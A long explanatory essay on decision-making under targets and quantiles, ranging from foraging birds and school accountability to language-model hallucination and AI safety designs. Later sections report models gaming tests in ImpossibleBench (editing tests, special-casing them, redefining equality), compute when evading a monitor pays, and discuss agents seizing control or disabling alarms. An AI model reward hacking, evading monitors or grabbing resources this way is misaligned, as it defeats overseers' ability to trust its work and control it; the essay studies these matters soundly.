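A quantile maximiser also sees no benefit in diversification, and Rostek advises against the method when the spread of outcomes matters. In her model of health insurance at fair prices, only an agent with τ = 0 insures fully. Of the others, some insure against a typical loss but ignore worse ones, and some buy no insurance.

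Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, apply quantile maximisation to decisions based on machine-learning predictions. A model gives the decision-maker a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. Kiyani et al. prove that well-designed sets contain all the information needed to maximise the quantile, and that the decision-maker should choose the action with the best worst-case result across the answers in the set.

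Suppose a patient has disease X with probability 0.90, Y with 0.07 and Z with 0.03, and the set contains X and Y. One treatment scores 10 against X but 2 against Y, and another scores 8 against X and 7 against Y. The rule selects the second, and would do so even if that treatment killed every patient with Z, because Z is outside the set. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, Kiyani and colleagues' method gave higher utility than rival methods at each level of safety.

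### The case for median utility

In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) defends maximising median utility as a general rule for rational choice. He wants to avoid Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a few dollars and promises an astronomically large reward. If utility has no upper limit, a large enough promise can make paying look worthwhile, however unlikely the stranger is to keep it. A median maximiser refuses, because such an unlikely reward doesn't affect the median. The median also exists for some gambles that have no average.

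Armstrong concedes that the median breaks both independence and continuity. He answers that the agent should choose once for its whole life, by listing every possible policy and taking the one with the highest median. He argues that independence has nothing to apply to when there is only one choice to make.

Combining many independent bets also brings the median gain per bet closer to the mean, because the two can't differ by more than one standard deviation, which shrinks as bets are added. A bet that gains 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 1 has a median of −1, so a median maximiser refuses it. A hundred independent bets like this have a median total gain of 60, equal to the mean, so a median maximiser accepts them as a group.

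Seatbelts are a harder case. Suppose each journey without one carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a driver will make 300,000 journeys. The total risk is 26%, so the driver's median outcome is survival with or without a belt, and a median maximiser never fastens it. Armstrong replies that people face many such risks. If there were ten of this size, a driver who took no precautions would have a 95% chance of dying. The median maximiser would then take precautions about three quarters of the time, just enough to bring its risk of death below 50%.

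Armstrong adds that the possibility of minor injuries would lower the risk of death, since the agent would also want to keep its chance of any injury below 50%. However, this protects the agent's life only if the precautions against injury also prevent death. Once an injury has put an outcome in the worse half, the median maximiser has no reason to stop the injury from becoming fatal.

A commenter on *Median utility rather than mean?* imagined a policy with three possible outcomes: one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the whole universe into paperclips. The median outcome is one pony, which ignores how bad the paperclip outcome is. Armstrong relies on large numbers of similar choices to correct such mistakes, but an agent has no such series to average over when a catastrophe can happen only once. He acknowledges that some rare events may matter more than the median allows, and suggests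 adding hypothetical choices so that the agent takes them into account.

*Against Expected Utility*, another post, calls the median only a first attempt and mentions Armstrong's later suggestion of averaging several quantiles. It argues that expected utility is justified only over an infinite series of bets. Critics replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not depend on repetition, and that an agent with bounded utility can resist the mugger. The post objects that a bound makes the agent undervalue large but likely rewards. If utility levelled off at around 1,000 lives, the agent would choose to save 1,000 people for certain over a 99% chance of saving 2,000 and a 1% chance of saving nobody. One critic pointed out that this shows only that the bound is too low.

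A pass/fail score has an upper bound of 1, so it offers much of the median's protection without violating independence. If the mugger is honest with probability one in a trillion, paying can raise the agent's chance of success by at most one in a trillion, and losing the money may well lower it by more. The protection fails if the agent has no other chance of reaching its target, because it would then give the mugger everything it had, just as the roulette player staked everything on red.

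### Plans that the agent will not carry out

An agent that violates independence can also change its mind after learning that something it had already taken into account has happened. Suppose a deal has a 30% chance of falling through and paying nothing. If it goes ahead, the agent can choose a safe contract that pays 60, or a risky one that pays 100 with probability 0.7 and 40 otherwise. The agent makes a plan before it knows whether the deal will go ahead, and can revise the plan afterwards.

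| Criterion | Safe plan, before the news | Risky plan, before the news | Safe contract, deal goes ahead | Risky contract, deal goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median result | 60 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Average of the worst half | 24 | 16 | 60 | 64 |
| Chance of reaching 100 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Expected shortfall from 100 | 58 | 42.6 | 40 | 18 |

An agent who maximises the median, or who minimises CVaR over the worst half of cases, plans to take the safe contract but switches to the risky one when the deal goes ahead. This is because the deal going ahead rules out the 30% of outcomes that paid nothing, which shifts the median and improves the results in the worst half. An agent who maximises the chance of reaching 100, or who minimises the expected shortfall, prefers the risky contract throughout.

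Other people can exploit an agent that changes its mind. If the agent holds the risky contract, it will pay 1 to swap it for the safe one before the news, and another 1 to swap back if the deal goes ahead. It then has the contract it started with and has lost 2.

*Against Expected Utility* accepts that a simple median maximiser would be inconsistent over time and, like Armstrong, proposes that it choose a whole policy and keep to it. In the example, the agent would have to take the safe contract when its criterion favoured the risky one. It could do so by adopting 60, the best median available at the start, as a fixed target, because the safe contract reaches 60 for certain and the risky one only 70% of the time. The CVaR agent can do the same by minimising its expected shortfall from 60. Both agents would then be pursuing a fixed target rather than recalculating a quantile.

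A fixed target avoids the problem because the chance of success today is the average of the chances after each possible piece of news, so improving the plan for one piece of news improves the whole plan. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses a version of this property to study processes that may die out before they reach a target. In this version, the best achievable chance of success never rises on average from one step to the next under any policy, and it stays level under an optimal one.

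Agents whose targets drift don't have this guarantee. Bordley and LiCalzi describe someone whose idea of an acceptable result changes at random over the years, so today's estimate of the future target differs from tomorrow's. They expect this to cause inconsistent plans, but note that the agent can at least foresee the problem and decide which options to keep open.

### Keeping track of what is still needed

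A consistent agent still has to remember how far it is from the target. Suppose it needs 100 over two rounds and earns either 40 or 60 in the first, with equal probability. In the second round, it can take a sure 40 or a coin toss for 60 or nothing. If it already has 60, it should take the sure 40, and if it has only 40, it should toss the coin. Its overall chance of success is 0.75. An agent that ignored its earnings would succeed only half the time, whichever option it chose.

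A Markov decision process is a general model of such problems. At each step, the agent is in some state s and chooses an action a, which earns a reward r(s, a) and determines the probabilities of the next state s′. An agent who maximises the expected total reward can ignore the rewards it has already earned. An agent with a target can't, so we add the amount still needed, λ, to the state. If V_t(s, λ) is the best chance of success at step t, then

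V_t(s, λ) = the maximum over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V_{t+1}(s′, λ − r(s, a)).

After the last step, the chance is 1 if λ is zero or less, and 0 otherwise. The agent works backwards from there, as in the calculation for a gambler with a few bets left. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) proves that the best policy for the enlarged problem also solves the original one. To follow this policy, the agent subtracts its rewards so far from the original target and looks up the best action for its state and the remainder.

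The same calculation can find the plan with the best quantile. The agent solves the problem for a range of targets and picks the highest target it can reach with the required probability. In the contract example, it can reach 60 with probability 0.7 but 100 with only 0.49, so its best median is 60.

Tracking the remainder makes the problem larger. With 1,000 states and 500 possible remainders, the agent has to calculate 500,000 values for each step instead of 1,000. If rewards can take any value, the agent may have to round the remainder to a grid, which can cause mistakes close to the target, where the score jumps.

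The agent needs much less memory if success means visiting a particular set of states at least once, because it only has to remember whether it has done so. *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) adds this fact to the state, which only doubles the number of states, however long the process runs. The paper shows that an optimal policy for the enlarged problem gives an optimal policy for the original one.

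## What people, animals and language models do when only passing counts

The agents in earlier sections worked out the best policy and followed it. Teachers, birds and language models may not do this, but the theory of targets still makes two predictions about them when only success counts. They should take more risk when the safe choice would miss the target, and they should devote no resources to cases that they can't bring up to the target.

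Critics of targets often worry that people will meet the measure without achieving its purpose. For example, a programmer might rewrite a failing test instead of repairing the program. The theory does not predict this, because it takes the result V as given and leaves the agent no way to tamper with the measurement. An agent that maximised its average score, with no target, would have the same incentive to tamper.

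### Birds that must last the night

A small bird has to eat enough on a winter day to survive the night. Suppose it has time for ten more visits and can choose between two feeders. One always gives 3 seeds. The other gives 6 seeds or none, with equal probability, so both give 3 on average.

| Seeds needed by dusk | Chance of survival, constant feeder | Chance of survival, variable feeder |
|---|---|---|
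| 25 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.38 |

The bird that needs 35 seeds should gamble, like the football team with time for one last throw. Its chance of survival rises to 0.55 if it switches to the constant feeder as soon as it is 6 seeds ahead of the average.

Behavioural ecologists call the general prediction the energy budget rule. If two food sources have the same average yield, an animal should choose the constant one when it expects to eat more than it needs and the variable one when it expects to eat less.

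In 1980, Caraco, Martindale and Whittam reported that juncos, small North American sparrows, switched in this way. Caraco followed this up in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981) with three series of aviary experiments, varying how long the birds went without food and how fast they could feed, but keeping the average of the variable reward equal to the constant one. The birds preferred constant food when they were gaining energy faster than they needed to cover a full day and night, and variable food when they were gaining energy too slowly. When intake just matched their needs, they preferred the constant food or had no clear preference.

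Later experiments mostly failed to reproduce the switch. Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013), in *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm*, credit the 1980 paper with transforming research on foraging, but find that most studies do not support the rule, even though journals probably favour positive results. They also find that the proportion of failures has grown over time.

Kacelnik and El Mouden also argue that nobody should have expected the early experiments to support the rule. It assumes that the animal knows the probabilities, as the bird in the table does, but a real bird has to learn them from a limited number of visits. They would replace this assumption with models of how animals learn and perceive, including Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference an animal can notice in a quantity is proportional to the size of that quantity.

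Animals also respond differently to different kinds of risk, which the rule does not explain. In experiments, they usually avoid risk or are indifferent to it when the amount of food varies, although in some studies their choice depends on how hungry they are. They consistently seek risk when the delay before food arrives varies. In theory the rule covers both cases, because a long wait before dusk leaves the bird with less food, just as an empty feeder does.

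The juncos therefore show that an animal can behave as the theory of targets predicts, but not that animals generally do. A bird in an aviary may also be following a habit that has little to do with its chance of surviving that night.

### Pupils near the pass mark

A hedger with a limited budget covers the states that add the most probability of reaching the target per unit of cost. A teacher with limited time faces much the same problem, and helps the pupils who need the fewest hours to pass.

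Suppose the pass mark is 50 and four pupils would score 20, 42, 47 and 70 without help. Each hour of tuition adds one mark, and the teacher has 11 hours.

| Aim | Hours for each pupil, weakest first | Pupils who pass | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most passes | 0, 8, 3, 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Lowest total shortfall | Any split that takes none of the first three past 50 | 1 to 3 | 30 |
| Lowest total squared shortfall | 11, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 30 |

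A teacher who counts passes gives no time to the weakest pupil, who can't reach 50, or to the strongest, who is already there. A teacher who minimises the total shortfall may help the weakest pupil but has no particular reason to, and would leave that pupil until last if they gained only half a mark per hour. Of the three, only a teacher who minimises the total squared shortfall helps the weakest pupil first.

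The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 held American schools to account for the share of their pupils who reached a set standard in reading and mathematics. Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied how both reforms affected test scores in the city's public schools. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much different groups' results changed rather than the results themselves.

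After each reform, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. In an earlier version of the study, Neal and Schanzenbach found only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest pupils. The gains were near the pass mark, with little at either end, as in the first row of the table.

The required standard differed between school years and grades, which allows a further check. If the explanation is right, a higher standard would shift teachers' attention towards stronger pupils, and a lower one would give weaker pupils a chance of passing and so make them worth teachers' time. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers devote to pupils of different abilities.

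They infer this from test scores and did not time the lessons, but teachers' accounts are consistent with it. In a presentation of the study, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press report in which a teacher recalls being told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", to cross off those who would pass if they took the test the next day, and to work with the rest. The presentation also cites the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings's interviews with teachers in Texas about how teachers changed their behaviour.

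Studies of school accountability elsewhere have found mixed results on which pupils gain, partly because the tests and standards differ. The Chicago data are strong evidence that the weakest pupils were neglected, but they do not show whether the pupils in the middle learned more or only got better at the test.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this persists partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

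When a test gives credit only for correct answers, a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday should still guess a date. The guess has about one chance in 365 of being right, and a wrong date scores no worse than "I don't know". An agent judged only on whether it reaches a financial target will gamble when it could have settled for a near miss, also because all failures count the same. The model gives up an honest "I don't know" instead of money.

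A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p expects p − L(1 − p) from answering. This is positive when

p > L/(1 + L).

With no penalty for a wrong answer, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A test-setter who wants a threshold of t can set the penalty at t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.

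Giving partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

These thresholds assume that the model, or its developer, wants the highest average score. Someone who needs to reach a target for the whole test should sometimes ignore them. Suppose a student needs 50 marks to pass and has one question left, on which a wrong answer loses 1 mark. If she has 49 marks, she should answer even at 10% confidence, because leaving it blank means failing. If she has 50, she should leave it blank even at 90% confidence, because a wrong answer would take her below the pass mark. Similarly, a penalty might not deter guessing when a developer cares only about first place on a leaderboard.

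Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its marking scheme might rank admitting ignorance below a fair answer with invented facts.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined only 1%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking, and a penalty of 1 would put both scores below zero.

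Hallucination has causes other than scoring. Models first learn by predicting text, and some facts follow no pattern that would make them predictable. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with this training alone should get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. Better scoring would not supply the missing facts, but it could encourage developers to build models that answer "I don't know" when they lack them.

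The argument also leaves open how much guessing a score causes, because it establishes only what the score rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Any effect would have to come through developers, who use scores to choose training data, methods and finished models.

### Telling the model how wrong answers count

Kalai and his co-authors propose writing the scoring rule into each question so that the model can adjust to it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this proposal. One test gave two small models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit.

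| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini had been declining most questions, but almost stopped doing so when given the pass/fail rule. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, while the share it got right rose by only 6. The rule hardly affected o4-mini, which already guessed nearly every time. This is direct evidence that a model can respond to a pass/fail score as the theory predicts, although an instruction to guess might have had the same effect without any score.

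A second test, run in February 2026, used four larger models and a check for hallucination. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. The table shows the average scores per question.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule: without check / with check | Penalty of 1, model not told, no check | Penalty of 1, model told: without check / with check |
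|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check reduces wrong answers but also discards some correct ones, which lowers every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raises every model's score. Even without the check, telling the models about the penalty raises their scores by 0.03 to 0.20.

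Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improves accuracy when the instructions state that there is no penalty. That comparison is less useful because the procedure was different. When its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of declining.

The remedy worked less well at higher penalties. The models usually declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but all four were still far too confident. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Stating the right threshold helps only if the model can tell when its confidence exceeds that threshold.

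Nobody trained a model under the new scores in these tests, so the tests do not show whether better benchmarks would lead to better models. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, and that the right penalty depends on the question. An invented weight limit for a lift could do much more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym, but a fixed penalty is the same for both. Dividing responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "probably in autumn".

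Some newer benchmarks penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and an index from −100 to 100. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero, so blind guessing no longer improves a model's score.

### Programs that pass without working

Developers usually judge a program by whether it passes a set of tests. A language model that can't write a correct program may still find a way to pass them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by setting tasks whose tests no correct program could pass.

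They started from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software. In some tasks they changed the expected result of one test so that it contradicted the written instructions. In others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so any pass meant that a model had exploited the tests.

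GPT-5 exploited the tests in 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and in 54% of those with contradictory tests, but in only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered result. More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, although the newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

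Claude models mostly edited the tests, even though they were told not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it, and others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

Small changes in a model's instructions and options had large effects. The table covers tasks with contradictory tests.

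| Change | Model | Exploitation before | Exploitation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop and report flawed tests (LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| The same | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| A similar instruction (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a human (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same | o3 | 49% | 12% |

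Letting a model hand over a task is like allowing "I don't know" as an answer in a factual test. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests reduced exploitation to almost nothing, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests preserved performance on those tasks and worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing the tests, but it did not stop other methods of exploitation.

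Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, and the average exploitation rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of a pass/fail score, because they used finished models and did not vary the rewards in their training. GPT-5's rate of exploiting the tests fell from 92% to 1% while the definition of a pass stayed the same, so the score alone can't explain that rate.

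Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions, the access to tests and the feedback, but not the credit for a partly successful program. We can work out what partial credit should do to an agent that maximises its average score. Suppose an honest attempt scores h, a successful exploit scores 1, and an exploit that a monitor catches loses L points. If the agent expects to escape detection with probability q, exploiting the tests pays when

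q > (h + L)/(1 + L).

With h = 0, this is the same threshold as for answering a question. If one test in ten is faulty, an honest program passes the other nine. It scores 0 if it must pass every test, but 0.9 if each test counts equally.

| Score for the honest program | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass/fail) | Any chance of escape | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 (partial credit) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

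Partial credit makes an exploit much less attractive here, but an agent certain to escape detection would still gain 0.1 from it. Credit for reporting a faulty task also makes the exploit less attractive, and would eliminate the gain if the report earned the full point.

A pass/fail score can also reduce the incentive to exploit the tests, because once an honest program passes them all, an exploit can't improve its score. With an open-ended score, such as the program's speed, tampering with the measurement can always raise the score further. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which o3 and other models interfered with the scoring program's timing function.

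The penalty needed to deter exploits depends on how often monitors catch them. Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 86–89% of exploits on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. At a 42% detection rate, an agent would escape 58% of the time, so under a pass/fail score a penalty of 1 would not deter it, and the penalty would have to be about 1.4 or more.

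## Artificial agents told to make success as likely as possible

A language model that has passed a set of tests has nothing more to gain from them. But some writers on AI safety argue that a more capable agent would keep acquiring resources without limit, however modest its target, if it could act indefinitely and its estimated probability of having succeeded always stayed below 1.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that has to make at least a million paperclips keeps making them after it reaches a million, because a sensible agent never puts the chance that it has failed at exactly zero, and making more paperclips reduces that chance. If it has to make exactly a million, it counts them repeatedly instead.

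### From a modest target to unlimited effort

The argument has four premises:

- The agent is never certain that it has succeeded.
- More resources, checking and protection always raise its chance of success.
- It values nothing except success.
- It always takes the option with the highest chance of success.

If all four hold, the agent never has a reason to stop.

The first premise is false in the hedging models. A hedger that can afford a perfect hedge is certain to succeed, so it has no use for more money. It can be certain because the model includes everything that could happen. A real agent has to allow for faulty sensors, mistaken memories and events that its model leaves out.

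A deadline can end the agent's efforts to make success more likely. If the agent must have made a million paperclips by midnight on Friday, nothing it does on Saturday can affect the result. Counting the paperclips on Saturday would not help either, because a count may raise or lower the agent's estimate of success but on average leaves it unchanged. Counting helps only while the agent can still replace a missing paperclip. However, a deadline does not limit what the agent does before it, and a goal of keeping a million paperclips in existence forever has no deadline.

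*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) offers some support for the second premise. Turner and Tadepalli consider a version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. If an agent values death most, swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple gives two new sets of preferences, and the agent stays alive under both. Survival is therefore the best choice under most ways of assigning the same values to the three endings. Turner and Tadepalli prove that similar tendencies arise in many kinds of decision-making, including some that do not maximise anything, as long as changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

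Their theorem counts possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. It also does not show how much power a particular agent would seek. A commenter on one of the posts discussed below points out that trying to take over the world would provoke opposition, so an agent with a small target might do better to make modest requests.

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success if it keeps to its task. Seizing control of everything around it would make success practically certain, but if it tried and failed, people would shut it down. The attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 99% likely to work. An agent with a 1% chance of success at its task would make the attempt if it were more than 1% likely to work. The second premise therefore holds fully only for an agent so powerful that it can seize resources without risk.

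A small penalty for effort changes the third premise. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each check halves the remaining chance of failure. With no penalty, it never stops checking. If the penalty for each check is a millionth of the value of success, it stops after 13 checks, when the chance of failure is about one in 800,000. If the penalty is a trillionth, it stops after 33. A tiny penalty is enough because each check reduces the chance of failure by only half as much as the one before.

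However, a penalty on effort discourages only laborious actions. Disabling an alarm, or getting rid of a person who might interfere, could take very little effort and remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure, so the agent would do it under either penalty. To prevent this, the penalty would also have to cover harm to other people, and somebody would have to specify what counts as harm.

A limit on resources also works if the agent can't change it, but the agent has a reason to try. Föllmer and Leukert's hedger has to work within its budget, but would enlarge that budget if it could.

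### Agents that settle for good enough

Without the fourth premise, the agent accepts any option it considers good enough. Economists call such an agent a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer may be no safer than a maximiser.

His example is an agent that values every paperclip equally and is content with an expected total of 9, so it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But if the agent can rewrite itself, it can also reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not, so the change can't lower the expected total. If the plan for making paperclips is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is easier.

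The inequality is correct, but as several commenters objected, it shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer. Making ten paperclips and stopping is also acceptable, and by definition the agent has no preference between the two. Armstrong replied that an indifferent agent needs some way to break ties, and that a safe one would have to be programmed explicitly to avoid becoming a maximiser. The danger therefore comes from a design that doesn't specify how the agent chooses between acceptable options.

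Another commenter found a case in which the satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, since it is enough, so her expected total at the start is only 8.5. If she turned herself into a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and her expected total would be 9.

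Sally has the same problem as the median maximiser that did not carry out its plan, and the same solution works. If she can commit at the start to refusing the first prize, she reaches 9 without rewriting anything. She then acts like a maximiser in this game only because no other plan reaches her threshold.

Stricter versions of the threshold also have odd effects. One reply points out that if the agent must never let its expected total fall below 9 again, it might blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate can't fall without new information. Other commenters worry that a satisficer would build a maximiser to do the work, and that the maximiser would carry on after the satisficer's target was met.

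### Four designs that people confuse

Much of the disagreement in the comments comes from people using "satisficer" for different designs. One commenter contrasts an agent that wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips with an agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth in any outcome. The first would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, since the expected total is 10, while the second would much rather have a sure 9.

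The table compares four designs for an agent with a target of 100. The gamble pays 1,000 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing.

| Design | Sure 100 or the gamble | Sure 99 or the gamble | Does a near-certain success leave it with a reason to do more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the chance of reaching 100 | Sure 100 | Gamble | Yes |
| Maximise the expected result, capped at 100 | Sure 100 | Sure 99 | Yes |
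| Accept any expected result of at least 100 | Either | Gamble | No, but it may do more anyway |
| Make the expected result exactly 100 | Sure 100 | Sure 99 in 400 cases out of 401, otherwise the gamble | No |

The first design has the step-shaped utility function discussed earlier. The second gives credit for near misses, but Bostrom's argument also applies to it, because any remaining doubt keeps its average slightly below 100. Armstrong likewise expects an agent with bounded utility to count its paperclips obsessively. The third can stop at 100, but would accept the gamble, whose expected result is 500, just as readily.

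The fourth design also counts an expected result that is too high as a failure. Given a choice between a sure 99 and the gamble, it picks at random, with probabilities that make the expected result exactly 100. It gains nothing from extra resources once it can meet its goal.

### Meeting an expected value set in advance

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops agents of the fourth kind. Its researchers call the goal an aspiration, a range that some quantity should fall into. They distinguish this from satisficing, in which the agent still treats more as better but stops searching at some point. They worry that any such measure is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

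*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can keep to an aspiration over many steps. With a single quantity, the agent first calculates the expected totals under a low and a high reference policy. It then finds where its aspiration lies between those totals and keeps the same relative position after every step.

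For example, suppose the agent's next action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. Its two reference policies would earn 0 and 200 on average from the good state, and 0 and 50 from the bad one, so their expected totals before it acts are 0 and 125. An aspiration of 25 is a fifth of the way from 0 to 125. The agent will aim for a fifth of the way up the range in whichever state it reaches, which is 40 in the good state and 10 in the bad one. These average 25, the original aspiration.

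An agent that follows this rule lowers its aim to 10 in the bad state, so it doesn't chase its losses. An agent that maximised its chance of reaching 25 would still need 25 in that state, and might have to gamble for it.

Dima and colleagues' full method handles several quantities at once, as when a shopper is told to buy ten apples or oranges in total and pay no more than €1 each. The agent needs one more reference policy than there are quantities, so with two quantities, three policies define a triangle of achievable averages. The agent shifts and shrinks its aspiration to fit the possibilities at each step, which guarantees that the expected totals satisfy the original instruction. Many courses of action usually satisfy it, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as how cautious they are.

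The guarantee assumes a correct model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. It also covers only the expected result. A gamble that pays 1,000 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise has an expected result of 100, so it meets an aspiration of 100 just as a certain payment of 100 would. SatisfIA suggests asking an AI to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. If the range applied only to the expected temperature change, an equal chance of five degrees of warming and three degrees of cooling would satisfy that part of the instruction. The agent's other criteria, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristic, have to rule out such gambles.

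### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take, ranks them by expected result and picks one at random from the top fraction, say the top 1%. Despite its name, it doesn't maximise a quantile of its results, as Rostek's agent does. Picking from the top 1% makes any given action at most 100 times likelier than it was in the trusted distribution. If one in a million of the trusted actions would be disastrous, the quantilizer's risk of disaster is at most one in 10,000, whereas a maximiser might choose the disastrous action every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten one. It also lists weaknesses: somebody has to supply the trusted distribution, a smaller fraction seems to improve performance until it suddenly causes failure, and a quantilizer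 has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

A related design sets a threshold and chooses at random among the options that meet it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that observes rewards between 0 and 1, some of which are false. The agent visits every state, then settles in a random state whose observed reward is at least 1 − √c, where c is the fraction of states with corrupted rewards. If 1% of states are corrupted, the threshold is 0.9. When c is small, the agent loses little true reward on average, because most of the states that look good are good. An agent that instead chose the state with the highest observed reward could end up in a corrupted state every time.

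### A sure 99 or a sure 100

A threshold can also abruptly change an agent's attitude to risk. Suppose an agent with a target of 100 can choose between a guaranteed amount s and a gamble that pays 1,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing.

The gamble reaches the target with probability p, and the sure amount reaches it only if s is at least 100. The gamble's expected shortfall is 100(1 − p), while a sure amount below 100 leaves a shortfall of 100 − s. An agent that minimises the expected shortfall therefore gambles only if p is greater than s/100. An agent that maximises the expected result gambles if p is greater than s/1,000. The table shows when each agent takes the gamble, for values of p below 1.

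| Sure amount | Maximises the chance of reaching 100 | Minimises the expected shortfall | Maximises the expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | p above 0 | p above 0.5 | p above 0.05 |
| 99 | p above 0 | p above 0.99 | p above 0.099 |
| 100 | Never | Never | p above 0.1 |
| 500 | Never | Never | p above 0.5 |

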